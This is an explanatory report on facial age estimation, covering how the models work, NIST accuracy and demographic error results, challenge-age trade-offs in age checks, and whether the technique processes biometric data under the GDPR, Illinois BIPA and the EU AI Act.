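# Estimating Age from Faces in Marketing, Healthcare and Age Checks: Ethics, Privacy and Data Rules

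## How software estimates age from a face

Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from an image of their face without identifying them. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, published a test of such software in 2014 and opened a continuing public evaluation in 2023. By then, lawmakers in several countries had begun to ask websites and shops for better age checks, and the technique was also being used in cosmetics and medicine.

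A fictional 45-year-old woman smokes, and most people would guess that she is 52. Three cameras photograph her in one week. A skincare company's app asks for a selfie, gives her skin a score of 52 and recommends a serum. A website with adult content also asks for a selfie and lets her in because its software estimates her age at 52, far above 18. Hospital staff take the usual identification photograph before she starts radiotherapy, and a research team later runs it through a model that also returns 52. The hospital example follows a real study of lung cancer patients, *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, in which researchers ran each patient's identification photograph through an age model and subtracted the patient's real age from the result.

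Age checks are the most visible use today. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult material, among the platforms that have deployed facial age estimation. Supermarkets have tried it at self-checkouts, and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to test it in 2026 for asylum seekers whose age is in doubt. Apple added a selfie option in iOS 27.2 for users in Australia, Brazil, Singapore and the UK who must confirm they are adults, according to the anoni.net community's *Selfie-based age estimation for adult confirmation in iOS 27.2* (2026). Cosmetics companies offer to estimate shoppers' skin age from selfies. In medicine, the work is still research. Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group behind the FaceAge model, runs a web portal where the public can submit a photograph,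 get an estimate and take part in a study.

### From photograph to decision

POST divides the process into capture, feature extraction and estimation. The software also has to find the face before it can extract features, and somebody has to act on the estimate.

The image may be a selfie, a frame from a shop camera or an old photograph on file. Apple asks users to centre their face on the screen and slowly turn their head in four directions. Models on the phone and on Apple's cloud servers analyse the images, and the phone combines the results. Apple says that nobody can see the selfie during the analysis and that it deletes the selfie afterwards, but the anoni.net community found no independent check of either claim. Some systems also use liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. This stops someone holding up a printed photograph. However, it does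 not stop a teenager in make-up, because the teenager is a living person, as Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics explained at a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*.

Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) describe the middle steps in detail in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*. They built a model, SwinAge, to compare applicants' faces with their declared dates of birth during enrolment in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. A detector first locates the face and marks the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until those points are as near as possible to fixed positions in a square 112 pixels wide. When Athar and colleagues left out this alignment, the same network's average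 error grew by more than a quarter. However, alignment assumes a nearly frontal view and distorts faces turned to the side.

Next, a neural network converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers. Training on faces of known age adjusts the network's millions of values until the list captures whatever in a picture goes with age, so nobody has to program it to look for wrinkles. Allgrove named skin texture, face shape and the ratios between parts of the face as typical cues. Athar and colleagues took about 29 million of SwinAge's 36 million values from a network that others had trained for face recognition. They kept those values fixed and trained only the rest, on 1.45 million enrolment photographs. This saves computing and makes the model less likely to memorise its training faces. It also means that the age estimate starts from numbers built for telling people apart, which matters for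 the dispute over biometric data.

Training works by penalising wrong guesses. If y is the age on record and ŷ the model's estimate, the penalty for SwinAge is

(1 − λ) · (y − ŷ)² / 2 + λ · (1 − exp(−(y − ŷ)² / 2σ²))

where λ climbs from 0 to 1 over the course of training and σ stays at 3 years. Early on, the squared term dominates, and a ten-year miss costs a hundred times as much as a one-year miss, which quickly pushes the model towards sensible guesses. Late in training the other term takes over, and it levels off: a three-year miss costs about 0.39, a ten-year miss 0.996 and a thirty-year miss hardly more. The reason is that some records are wrong. If a clerk has typed in a date of birth that makes a middle-aged man ten years old, a squared penalty would keep dragging the model towards that mistake, and the flatter one largely ignores it.

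SwinAge outputs a single age. Other models assign a probability to every age and report the weighted average, so a face with an even chance of being 20 or 24 is estimated as 22. Developers can also train a model to classify only whether someone is over 18. Christopher Gaul of the face-biometrics company Cognitec told the workshop that his firm's yes-or-no model wrongly flagged fewer adults as under-age than its age estimator did. He also said that estimators tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. Poor photographs strengthen this tendency, so teenagers have a reason to submit blurred ones.

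An estimate becomes a decision only when someone applies a rule to it. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard on age assurance, separates the provider that produces an age result from the "relying party", the shop or website that decides what to do with it. The provider may only need to report "over 18", not an age. Where the legal age is 18, a common UK rule sets a challenge age of 25. A woman of 45 passes easily. A 17-year-old estimated at 24 has to prove their age some other way, but a 17-year-old estimated at 26 gets in, which is a false positive.

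Athar and colleagues propose instead that the system flag an applicant only if the declared and estimated ages fall on opposite sides of a threshold and the estimate differs from the threshold by more than a set margin. In one setting, the margin is 1.8 years for a threshold of 18. Someone who claims to be 19 would then go to a human operator if the estimate is 15, but would be judged on their documents if it is 17.

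### Four kinds of age

Chronological age, the age that laws refer to, is the time since birth. Apparent age is how old a person looks to human observers or to a model. *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025) explains that developers often train on apparent age because human raters can easily supply the labels. The paper also calls chronological age "biological age", which can cause confusion because in medicine biological age means how far the body has aged, judged by health outcomes. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues note in *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs* (2025) that no single clock measures biological age directly. Researchers have tried to estimate it from brain scans and chest X-rays as well as faces, according to the review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*.

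Skin age, a cosmetics company's score for how old a person's skin looks, is the most loosely defined of the four. Another review, *Skin aging*, lists the signs that software can measure in a picture, including wrinkles, changes in pigment, and loss of volume and elasticity. Each company decides how to weigh these signs, and nobody can use a birth certificate or later health record to prove the score wrong.

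A website, a skincare company and a hospital would each want a different kind of age for a 45-year-old smoker who looks 52. The website wants her chronological age, so the extra seven years are an error, though a harmless one because she is far above the age limit. The skincare company wants her skin age and can use the extra years to sell her serum. The hospital researchers want her biological age and would treat the extra years as a possible finding about her health.

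Bontempi and colleagues trained FaceAge on 56,304 photographs labelled with chronological age, many of them of actors, politicians and other well-known people. They assumed that these people were of average health, so their biological and chronological ages were about the same. If the model then overestimates a patient's age, they treat the excess as a finding about the patient's body rather than an error. The gap between estimated and chronological age is the gap between biological and chronological age plus the model's own error.

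A single photograph cannot separate those two parts. Averaging over many people can, to some extent, because random errors cancel out. Bontempi and colleagues found that cancer patients looked on average 4.79 years older than they were, compared with 0.35 years for a set of presumed healthy people. Errors that all run in one direction, such as any caused by a clinic's lighting, would not cancel out.

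This means a doctor can learn little from the smoker's estimated age of 52 alone. Among the cancer patients, current smokers looked about 33 months older than the others, which is less than half of the seven-year gap between her estimate and her real age of 45. The rest could come from heredity, sun or model error. The model is off by about four years on average even among people over 60, the only group whose training photographs the team checked by hand, and she is younger than that. The software measures how old a face looks, and calling the result a biological age depends on the link the team found between looking older and dying sooner.

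These purposes also conflict. A model that estimated everyone's actual age perfectly would be ideal for the website but useless to the hospital, because the gap between estimated and actual age would always be zero. The Aadhaar design treats a gap between estimated and declared age as a hint that the applicant has lied. But Athar and colleagues had only declared ages to train and test on, so some of the errors they count may be cases where the declared age was false and the model was right.

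### Estimation, verification and recognition

Age assurance covers all ways of establishing or estimating someone's age. Apple's options for confirming adulthood include all three methods that ISO/IEC distinguishes. Scanning a passport is age verification, which works out age from a trusted date of birth. Taking a selfie is age estimation. Using a credit card is age inference, because the card doesn't show an age but a bank would not have issued it to a child. Services can also use the methods in sequence, estimating everyone's age from their face and asking for a document only when the estimate is too close to the age limit.

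Biometric Update's *How we talk when we talk about age assurance* complains that people still treat "age assurance" and "age verification" as the same thing, and Gaul called Cognitec's yes-or-no face model age verification even though it doesn't check any records. The difference matters to users because verification usually involves a document with a name on it and estimation does not.

An age estimator turns a face into numbers without comparing them with anyone else's. Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers called a face template, which it can compare with other templates to identify someone or check whether two pictures show the same person. Because of this difference, NIST tests age estimation and face recognition in separate programmes.

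A single age check can still involve both age estimation and face recognition. A service that accepts a scanned passport must check that it belongs to the person holding it, and ISO/IEC lists face recognition as one way to do this. A user who takes a selfie cannot tell from the screen alone whether the software is estimating an age or matching a face to a passport photograph. ISO/IEC's definition of age analysis excludes uniquely identifying anyone, but whether a particular product fits the definition depends on what it computes and keeps.

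### Personal data, lawful basis, consent and proportionality

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person. A clear photograph of a face normally counts even without a name, because people who know the person can recognize them. The main European law on personal data is the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and the UK has its own version. POST notes that facial age estimation falls under the UK version because it processes facial images. Marshalkin (2026, *Position*), who works for the identity-checking company Sumsub, argues that age models do not process biometric data but accepts that facial images remain personal data. Deleting the picture a second later reduces the risk, but the law still applies to the processing before deletion. The GDPR adds stricter rules for biometric data used to identify someone, and lawyers and regulators still disagree about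 what counts as biometric data.

A lawful basis is the legal ground that an organisation must have before it uses personal data. The GDPR recognises six: consent, a contract, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. A website that must keep children out under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 might rely on its legal duty. A skincare app has no such duty, so it would more naturally ask for consent.

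Consent must be informed and freely given, so the person must know who is collecting the image and why, and be able to refuse without losing out. The smoker can close the skincare app and buy her serum elsewhere. On the website, she has less choice if a face scan is the only way in than if she can show a document instead. In a hospital, she may worry that refusing would affect her treatment. Medical research can go ahead without consent. In the FaceAge study, the Dutch patients had agreed to the collection of their data, but ethics boards in Boston waived consent for the older Harvard photographs.

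An intrusion is proportionate if it is needed for its aim and no greater than the aim justifies. According to POST, both Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office, its data protection regulator, expect age checks to be necessary and proportionate and to collect as little data as possible. Public authorities must also satisfy human rights law on privacy and free expression. The test still applies when people consent, so under the GDPR an app whose users have all agreed must still collect no more data than it needs. Whether estimating age from a face is proportionate depends partly on what a less intrusive method could achieve, and partly on whether the estimate works well enough to serve its aim.

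## How often age estimates are wrong, and for whom

Suppliers usually describe the accuracy of age-estimation software by its mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction. For n people with true ages y and estimates ŷ, the formula is

(1/n) · Σ |ŷ − y|

If the software puts a 17-year-old at 21, a 25-year-old at 24 and a 34-year-old at 33, the errors are 4, 1 and 1 years, and the mean absolute error is 2 years.

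A shop selling alcohol cares less about that average than about who passes. With a pass mark of 18, the 17-year-old in this example can buy beer. With a challenge age of 25, the shop asks her for proof of age, but also asks the 25-year-old whom the software put at 24. He is a false negative, someone old enough whom the system fails to pass. The false positive rate is the share of under-age people who pass. It depends on the software, the challenge age and how old the under-age people are, since a 17-year-old is far more likely than a 14-year-old to be estimated at 25 or over.

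### A worked example

If the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, overestimates are as common as underestimates and large errors are rare. The mean absolute error is then about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so an average error of 2.5 years means a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. A 17-year-old would pass a check set at 18 whenever the software overestimated her age by a year or more, which would happen about 37% of the time. Her chance of passing would fall to 10% with a pass mark of 21 and 0.5% with a pass mark of 25.

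The same margin also blocks some adults. If the software must estimate an age of at least 25, a 22-year-old passes only when it overestimates his age by three years or more, so he fails about 83% of the time. Half of 25-year-olds fail, as does about one in eighteen 30-year-olds.

Real errors do not centre on zero. Gaul remarks that estimators make young people too old and old people too young, and the way they are trained explains why. A blurred selfie could show someone of 17 or someone of 27. An estimator trained to minimise squared error guesses the average age of the training faces that look like it, and if the training data contain many more people of 27 than of 17, that average is close to 27. The less a picture reveals, the more the estimate drifts towards the average age of the training data. If the drift adds one year to a 17-year-old's estimate, her chance of passing rises from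 37% to 50% at a pass mark of 18, from 10% to 17% at 21 and from 0.5% to 1.3% at 25. The same drift helps the 22-year-old, who now fails 74% of the time at a pass mark of 25.

### NIST's continuing evaluation

The largest independent source of figures is NIST's evaluation, which any developer may enter for free. NIST accepts a new algorithm from each developer at most once every four months and tests it on photographs that the developers never see. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, reported on the first six algorithms, and by August 2025 their updated tables covered 33. The four main sets of photographs total about 11.5 million images, according to Hanaoka (2025) in *FATE*, and NIST (2026) describes how officials took them.

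| Photographs | Images | People | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | At US consulates in Mexico; some are photographs of printed photographs |
| Border crossings | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | By webcam at entry to the US, often off-angle and badly lit |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | By US police after an arrest, mostly facing the camera |
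| Immigration applications | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | In US immigration offices, on a plain background, without glasses |

The visa set includes children from infancy. NIST also used it in 2014, which allows a direct comparison. The best mean absolute error on these pictures fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. The immigration set includes people born all over the world, so it is the main source for differences between groups.

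NIST runs two tests aimed at age checks. In the "Challenge 25" test, it counts how many 17-year-olds the software estimates to be 25 or over. The main figure is an average of twelve rates, one for each sex in each of six regions of birth. The child online safety test is based on a setting like a chat room for 13- to 16-year-olds. NIST counts how many children of those ages the software places in the right band, and how many people outside it the software wrongly places there. ROC (2024), a US supplier, explains that one of these rates covers people aged 17 to 22 whom the software estimates to be 13 to 16. NIST calls these errors false positives too, although here the danger is that an adult could be let in among children.

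On immigration photographs, the best Challenge 25 result has improved quickly. Biometric Update reported a lowest false positive rate of 4.7% in May 2024 and 2.4% that October. By August 2025 the French company Idemia had reached 1.9%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the German company Dermalog led the results of 15 May 2026 with 1.7%. Two earlier Dermalog algorithms had passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds. The margin of error on the 1.7% is one percentage point either way, so the leaders since October 2024 are close to a tie. Border photographs are harder, and in the first round the best algorithm passed 13% of 17-year-olds on them.

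The child-safety results are weaker. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 an algorithm from the British supplier Yoti placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the right band, and wrongly put 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in it. In a chat room meant for 13- to 16-year-olds, about four in ten of those teenagers would have had to prove their age another way. Measured in years, the software does well on children. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months on average for babies under one, against 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. But the bands are so narrow that if errors averaged 2 years and followed a normal curve, a 14-year-old would still pass a check set at 16 about one time in five. According to PPC Land's *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026), Ofcom's view is that current tools separate adults from under-18s reasonably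 well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

### How far real results lie from the worked example

In the August 2025 tables, Cognitec's algorithm had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years on immigration photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the same figure as in the worked example. A normal curve predicts that 0.5% of 17-year-olds would pass an age check set at 25, but 2.7% did, about five times as many. Part of the gap arises because the error was measured on slightly older people and the pass rate gives each of the twelve groups equal weight. The errors also didn't follow a normal curve. Half were smaller than 2.0 years, compared with 2.1 under a normal curve, and the standard deviation of their sizes was 2.2 years, compared with 1.9. Small errors and very large ones were both more common than a normal curve predicts, and the large overestimates let under-age people through.

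Hanaoka and colleagues warn against choosing software for age checks by mean absolute error. Algorithms from Incode and Neurotechnology had almost the same error on the immigration photographs, 3.1 and 3.2 years. But when the threshold for passing was an estimated age of 25, Incode's algorithm passed 5% of 17-year-olds and Neurotechnology's passed 17%.

The size of the error depends as much on the picture as on the software. An algorithm from Brno University of Technology was off by an average of 2.8 years on mugshots of young adults and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Estimates from border webcam pictures were worse than those from office camera pictures of the same people, and one supplier's software returned no estimate for 4% of the border pictures. Glasses increased the error for four of the first six algorithms. When one of the NIST researchers filmed himself for a minute with his phone,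 his estimated age fluctuated as he talked, smiled and frowned.

Algorithms also misjudge some people's ages consistently. NIST bought 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose almost every day since 2000. The first six algorithms tested nearly always overestimated his age, by around five years, and among the 33 tested later, the average error for him ranged from 3 years to almost 11. Nobody knows why. A teenager whose age was overestimated this consistently would pass age checks repeatedly, and an average error over thousands of people wouldn't reveal the problem. The estimates for Kalina also varied from day to day, with a standard deviation of about two years even for the steadiest algorithms.

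Age estimates vary between selfies of the same person, so a teenager who fails a check may pass by trying again. If each attempt were independent, a teenager with a 10% chance of passing on one selfie would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three. The real gain is smaller for most people because part of the error stays the same across a person's selfies, but an operator that allows unlimited retries still weakens its pass mark.

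### What the evaluation leaves out

NIST has no large set of phone selfies, the kind of picture most websites use. It tests stored photographs, so it cannot measure live sessions in which a user moves closer to a lamp or tries again. It also does not test make-up, disguises or attempts to fool the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues stress that the evaluation is not a certification and sets no minimum standard. It covers only the age estimate, whereas a working age check also includes liveness detection and a fallback for people who fail.

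Cognitec claims that a yes-or-no model refuses fewer adults. NIST has tested separate functions, submitted by developers, that only report whether someone is above a threshold age, and they did no better than comparing an ordinary age estimate with the threshold. However, PPC Land notes that five of the first six developers had built the yes-or-no function by calling their own estimator, so the comparison provides little evidence about purpose-built models. NIST has since asked developers to submit the function only if it does something more sophisticated.

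Suppliers argue that NIST's evaluation makes their algorithms look worse than they are. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, says mugshots are the closest thing in NIST's collection to phone selfies because they contain more detail. In border photographs, the pupils are on average only 38 pixels apart. For mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30 with 120 to 199 pixels between the pupils, NIST measured an average error of 1.71 years for Yoti's newest algorithm. Tombs sees this as confirmation of the company's internal tests.

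Tombs has a point about resolution, and the 1.71 figure is NIST's. But he chose the group it covers, and results on police photographs of 25-year-old white men are a poor guide to how accurately the software estimates the age of a 14-year-old girl in a dim bedroom. Yoti's previous algorithm was off by an average of 2.4 years on mugshots of 18- to 24-year-olds and 4.3 years on border photographs.

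For children, the supplier's figures and the independent ones differ more clearly. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), compares them. In its own tests in 2024, Yoti reported an average error of about 1.3 years among 13- to 17-year-olds and slightly less, about 1.2 years, among 6- to 12-year-olds. NIST tested the whole range from 6 to 17 on visa photographs and found an error of about 2.0 years. NIST's images were different and perhaps harder, so the gap does not show that Yoti's numbers are false. But a company that tests its software on pictures it collected itself will tend to get a better result, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

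Suppliers use results from NIST's independent tests in their advertising. In March 2026 ROC (2026) announced that it ranked first in the world on mugshots, counting only each supplier's latest algorithm. In July Bynn Intelligence (2026) announced first place for recognising 13- to 16-year-olds. Both claims can be true because the rankings shift with age, demographics, resolution and threshold, as Singal (2026) explains in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*. A buyer needs results for its own age limit, cameras and customers.

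### Sex, region of birth and skin tone

In NIST's first report, the average error was higher for women than for men with every algorithm, in every set of photographs and every age band. False positives are also mostly more common for female faces. In the August 2025 tables, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25. Yoti's newest algorithm at the time passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. The mix of ages differs between the girls and boys in these samples, which can distort the comparison, but the gap also appears among 17-year-olds alone.

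NIST does not record skin tone. It uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity because software may react to many features that vary between populations, such as cheekbones, jaws and eyebrows, as well as to skin. In the most extreme case, an early Neurotechnology algorithm with a challenge age of 25 wrongly passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa, against 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. At the same challenge age, one of the most accurate algorithms, from the Slovak company Innovatrics, passed none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe, 2% of the boys born in East Africa and 17% of the girls born there. In Hanaoka's comparison of April 2025, the lowest average error was 1.8 years, for men born in Eastern Europe, and the highest was 3.3 years, for women born in East Africa.

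The usual explanation for these differences is training data. DSIT cites a survey of the face collections that academics used between 2015 and 2020. In those that recorded ethnicity, 80% of the subjects were white. One supplier told DSIT that its software does badly on people with Down's syndrome or facial differences because they rarely appear in such collections. NIST's tables lend the explanation some support. If some faces were inherently harder to read, all the algorithms should struggle with the same ones, but different developers' algorithms fail on different groups. Dermalog's second algorithm, for example, passed 31% of East European girls aged 17 and only 11% of East African girls, the reverse of the common pattern. Training data explains the near-universal gap between the sexes less well, unless most developers train on similarly skewed collections, and NIST has no settled explanation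 for that gap.

More training data may not remove every difference in accuracy. A testing body told DSIT that the tools do worse on darker skin in low light, and an academic added that nobody yet knows how lighting and skin tone interact or whether extra training pictures would help. In poor light, facial features may not show up in the image. Researchers cannot settle this with NIST's office photographs. Auditors compared results by skin tone for Olay's skin-age tool, but such comparisons remain rare for age checks.

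There is good evidence that errors for the worst-served groups are falling. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that ROC's February 2026 algorithm had the lowest errors yet for people born in West Africa, 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. In the May 2026 results, Innovatrics's errors for East African men and women fell below 3.5 years, and Cognitec's error for East African women also fell.

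Whether the gaps are closing depends on how one measures them. Over three successive Yoti algorithms, the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who passed at 25 fell from 9.0% to 6.3% to 5.6% for girls and from 1.2% to 0.9% to 0.8% for boys. The difference shrank from about eight percentage points to about five, but girls remained about seven times as likely to pass. Between ROC's two algorithms in the same tables, the ratio of girls' to boys' pass rates grew from under two to about three, even though both rates fell.

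NIST (2026) measures inequality between regions with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and where 0 means perfect equality. It can mislead when errors are rare. For 17-year-old boys in August 2025, Dermalog's second algorithm had the most equal results of all, with a Gini of 0.14, and Idemia's second had the least equal, at 0.75. Yet Dermalog's passed between 5% and 9% of the boys from every region, while Idemia's passed 3% of West Africans and under 1% of everyone else. A regulator that looked only at the Gini would choose Dermalog's algorithm over Idemia's, even though Idemia's passed a smaller share of boys from every region.

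### What limits accuracy

DSIT's study looks for the causes behind these numbers, using a literature review and interviews with suppliers, testers, businesses, officials, charities and academics. The main shortage is of children's faces. Collections of adult faces run to millions of people, but interviewees put the usable sets of children at tens or at most hundreds of subjects. Suppliers need a parent's consent for under-13s, and one company that looked into building a large, representative test collection found that it would cost several million pounds and not pay for itself within three to five years. Age labels in public collections are also unreliable, and few collections include the short live clips that developers need to make software resist replayed images.

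The study discusses a shared image database as a remedy but has little evidence of how much it would help. The suppliers at its workshop could not say how much accuracy they would gain from better data, and some interviewees expected only a marginal improvement. Interviewees also agreed that even perfect data would not eliminate errors, because people age at different speeds and a picture shows only some of the evidence of a person's age.

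NIST has tested one way to reduce error below that floor. Some developers submitted a function that also takes an older photograph of the same person and their age in it. Idemia's error fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years, and Dermalog's from 4.8 to 3.8. By comparing how old someone looked in the earlier photograph with their actual age at the time, the software can correct for a face like Kalina's. But the operator then needs a photograph of the user at a known age, which anonymous selfie checks are meant to avoid asking for.

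DSIT also doubts how well NIST's results apply to Britain. NIST does not publish full details of its photographs, so it is unclear how closely they resemble British users, especially children. DSIT lists phone pictures and children among the possible gaps that a UK test could fill.

### Who pays for a higher challenge age

An operator that is worried about false positives can always raise the challenge age. NIST calculates what this costs by weighting the errors across ages. It combines the rates at which 13- to 17-year-olds pass, giving the older ones more weight because they are more likely to try, and sets them against the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who fail. The results for two algorithms on immigration photographs, from the suppliers Regula and Viante.AI, look like this:

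| Challenge age | Regula: children who pass | Regula: adults who fail | Viante.AI: children who pass | Viante.AI: adults who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 37.0% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 0.3% | 18.8% |

The effect of a challenge age of 25 therefore depends heavily on the software. Viante.AI's algorithm has to be set to 31 to keep out as many children as Regula's does at 25, and it then turns away 50% more adults. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 with Regula's algorithm stops only about two more children per thousand who try, and turns away 64 more adults per thousand.

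Nearly all of these adults are young. Regula's algorithm fails 12.6% of adults. If it refused everyone from 18 to 24 and nobody older, it would fail about 13%, because those are seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71. A 20-year-old has to produce a document almost every time.

Those who favour a high threshold argue that wrongly passing a child is worse than wrongly failing an adult. The child may see pornography or buy alcohol, while the adult only has to prove their age another way and, with a good fallback, is not shut out for long. A higher threshold also narrows some of the gaps between groups. With Yoti's algorithm, the gap between the pass rates of girls and boys shrinks from nearly five percentage points at a threshold of 25 to about one at 28.

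This argument holds only if the refused adult has another way to prove their age. The UK has no national identity card and many people have no passport, so DSIT warns that a significant share of children and adults could be shut out wherever the estimate leads to a document check. Adults who do have a document must give their name to a site that promised not to need it, so young adults lose the privacy advantage of estimation. Some asylum seekers, whose age is disputed because they lack trusted papers, may have no simple fallback.

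Errors that run in one direction also affect some groups more than others. If the software overestimates women's ages, more girls get in and fewer women have to show a document. In the May 2026 results, an algorithm submitted by the US company Entrust wrongly refused 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. An operator could in theory set a different age threshold for each group, but the software would then have to infer users' sex and ethnic origin as well as estimate their age, which would intrude on them more than the unequal errors do.

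DSIT found little evidence of how many children are harmed, or how many adults lose access, because an estimate was wrong. Until someone measures both, the choice between 25 and 28 is mainly a judgement about how much to inconvenience young adults to keep one child out.

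## Whether an age estimate uses biometric data

Biometric data is data computed from bodily features, but laws differ on whether it must also be able to identify the person. In the EU and the UK, classifying the data as biometric can mean that a website needs a user's explicit consent before estimating their age. In Illinois, it can expose a company to damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Martin Sas, a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, surveyed the overlapping rules and found that few mention facial age estimation, according to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation raises technical, legal, interdisciplinary questions*.

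### Four definitions and one selfie

Suppose the 45-year-old smoker takes her selfie for the adult website. The software turns the picture into a list of numbers and estimates from them that she is 52. The website receives only the result that she is over 18. The supplier deletes the selfie and the numbers a second or two later, and nobody learns her name. Whether this check uses biometric data depends on which of the four main legal definitions applies.

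| Rule | What it covers | Her age check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 4(14) | Data from technical processing of bodily features that allows or confirms unique identification | Depends on whether the numbers could single her out |
| GDPR Article 9 | Biometric data that someone processes in order to identify a person uniquely | Not covered |
| BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy act | A scan of hand or face geometry | Arguably covered |
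| EU AI Act, Article 3(34) | Data from technical processing of bodily features | Covered on the wording |

The GDPR's general definition of biometric data is in Article 4(14). The selfie alone does not meet it, because Recital 51, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, excludes photographs unless someone processes them by a technical means that allows unique identification. The list of numbers does result from technical processing of her face, so whether it is biometric data depends on whether it could identify her.

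Article 9 bans the processing of special category data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Biometric data falls into this group only if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, so it is not special category data when a website only uses it to check whether a visitor is over 18. If the website kept the numbers from her face to recognise her on her next visit, Article 9 would apply from the moment of collection, even if the website never learned her name (UK Information Commissioner's Office, *Biometric data guidance*, 2024).

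A photograph of a face can also come under Article 9 even if it isn't used to identify anyone. The ICO notes that biometric data may count as health data, or as data about ethnic origin, if the organisation intends to infer that information from it. So the hospital researchers who study the smoker's photograph for signs of her health would probably be handling special category data.

BIPA is worded differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* lists a "scan of hand or face geometry" among the biometric identifiers without requiring that it identify anyone. Only a separate term, "biometric information", is limited to information used to identify an individual. The supplier could point out that the act excludes photographs and demographic data, and that an age is demographic data. The smoker could reply that she objects to the measurement of her face, which is neither a photograph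 nor demographic data. Marshalkin, citing *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), reads Illinois decisions as applying the act to face geometry taken from photographs, whatever the purpose. Shoppers have also sued cosmetics companies under the act. The smoker could not bring such a claim over her hospital photograph, because the act excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting.

The EU AI Act's definition of biometric data repeats the GDPR's words about technical processing and bodily characteristics but omits the requirement that the data allow identification. On that wording, the list of numbers is biometric data even if it could never single her out. The act also defines a "biometric categorisation system" as one that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data. Marshalkin counts age among those categories, so the act's duties for high-risk systems could apply.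 Suppliers have a counter-argument, because under one of the act's recitals "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition.

### The argument from purpose

Suppliers who want to stay outside Article 9 argue as follows:

1. Article 9 applies to biometric data only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely.
2. A website that estimates a user's age wants to know how old she is, and has no interest in who she is.
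3. The software does not compare her face with any other face.
4. Article 9 therefore does not apply, even if the software produces biometric data along the way.

The ICO accepted this reasoning in a project with the British supplier Yoti. In November 2020, Yoti joined the regulator's "sandbox", a scheme in which the ICO advises organisations on products still in development. Yoti wanted to extend its age estimator to children aged 6 to 12. During the project, the two sides added the question of biometric data to the plan.

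According to Yoti's account in the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2022), its age estimation tool keeps no images and searches no database. The ICO contrasted this with live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Every template used in live facial recognition counts as special category data, whether or not it produces a match, because the aim is to identify people. Yoti's tool sorts people by age, so the ICO concluded that it would not process special category data.

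To reach that conclusion, the ICO had to correct its guidance. Under the old text, anyone who used biometrics to learn something about a person, make a decision about them or treat them differently had to comply with Article 9. An age check does all of these. The ICO now describes such uses as "likely" to involve unique identification, and tells any organisation that believes its use is an exception to record its reasons and evidence in its impact assessment.

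The correction was legally right, since the old text went further than Article 9. However, an operator can now claim the exception based on its own account of what it is doing. The ICO relied on Yoti's description of the tool and reported no technical test of its own.

The ICO also left the Article 4(14) question open. It assumed that the tool processed biometric data and said a detailed assessment was outside the project's scope. It reasoned that Yoti was processing personal data anyway, so the label "biometric" would add little to Yoti's duties unless Article 9 also applied.

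Yoti (2025) states that its tool processes no special category data, as the ICO found, but goes further by claiming that users "are not individually identifiable". If that were true in the legal sense, the images would not be personal data, yet the ICO treated them as personal data. Biometric Update's *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech* reports that Yoti had already objected in 2021, when the ICO wrote that age estimation "may" be based on biometric data.

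For the rest of Europe, the main support for the purpose argument comes from *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*, issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The guidelines give the example of a shop owner who wants to match advertisements to customers' sex and age. Article 9 does not apply if the camera system only detects physical characteristics to classify people and does not create templates to identify them. Article 9 does apply if the system also handles other special category data.

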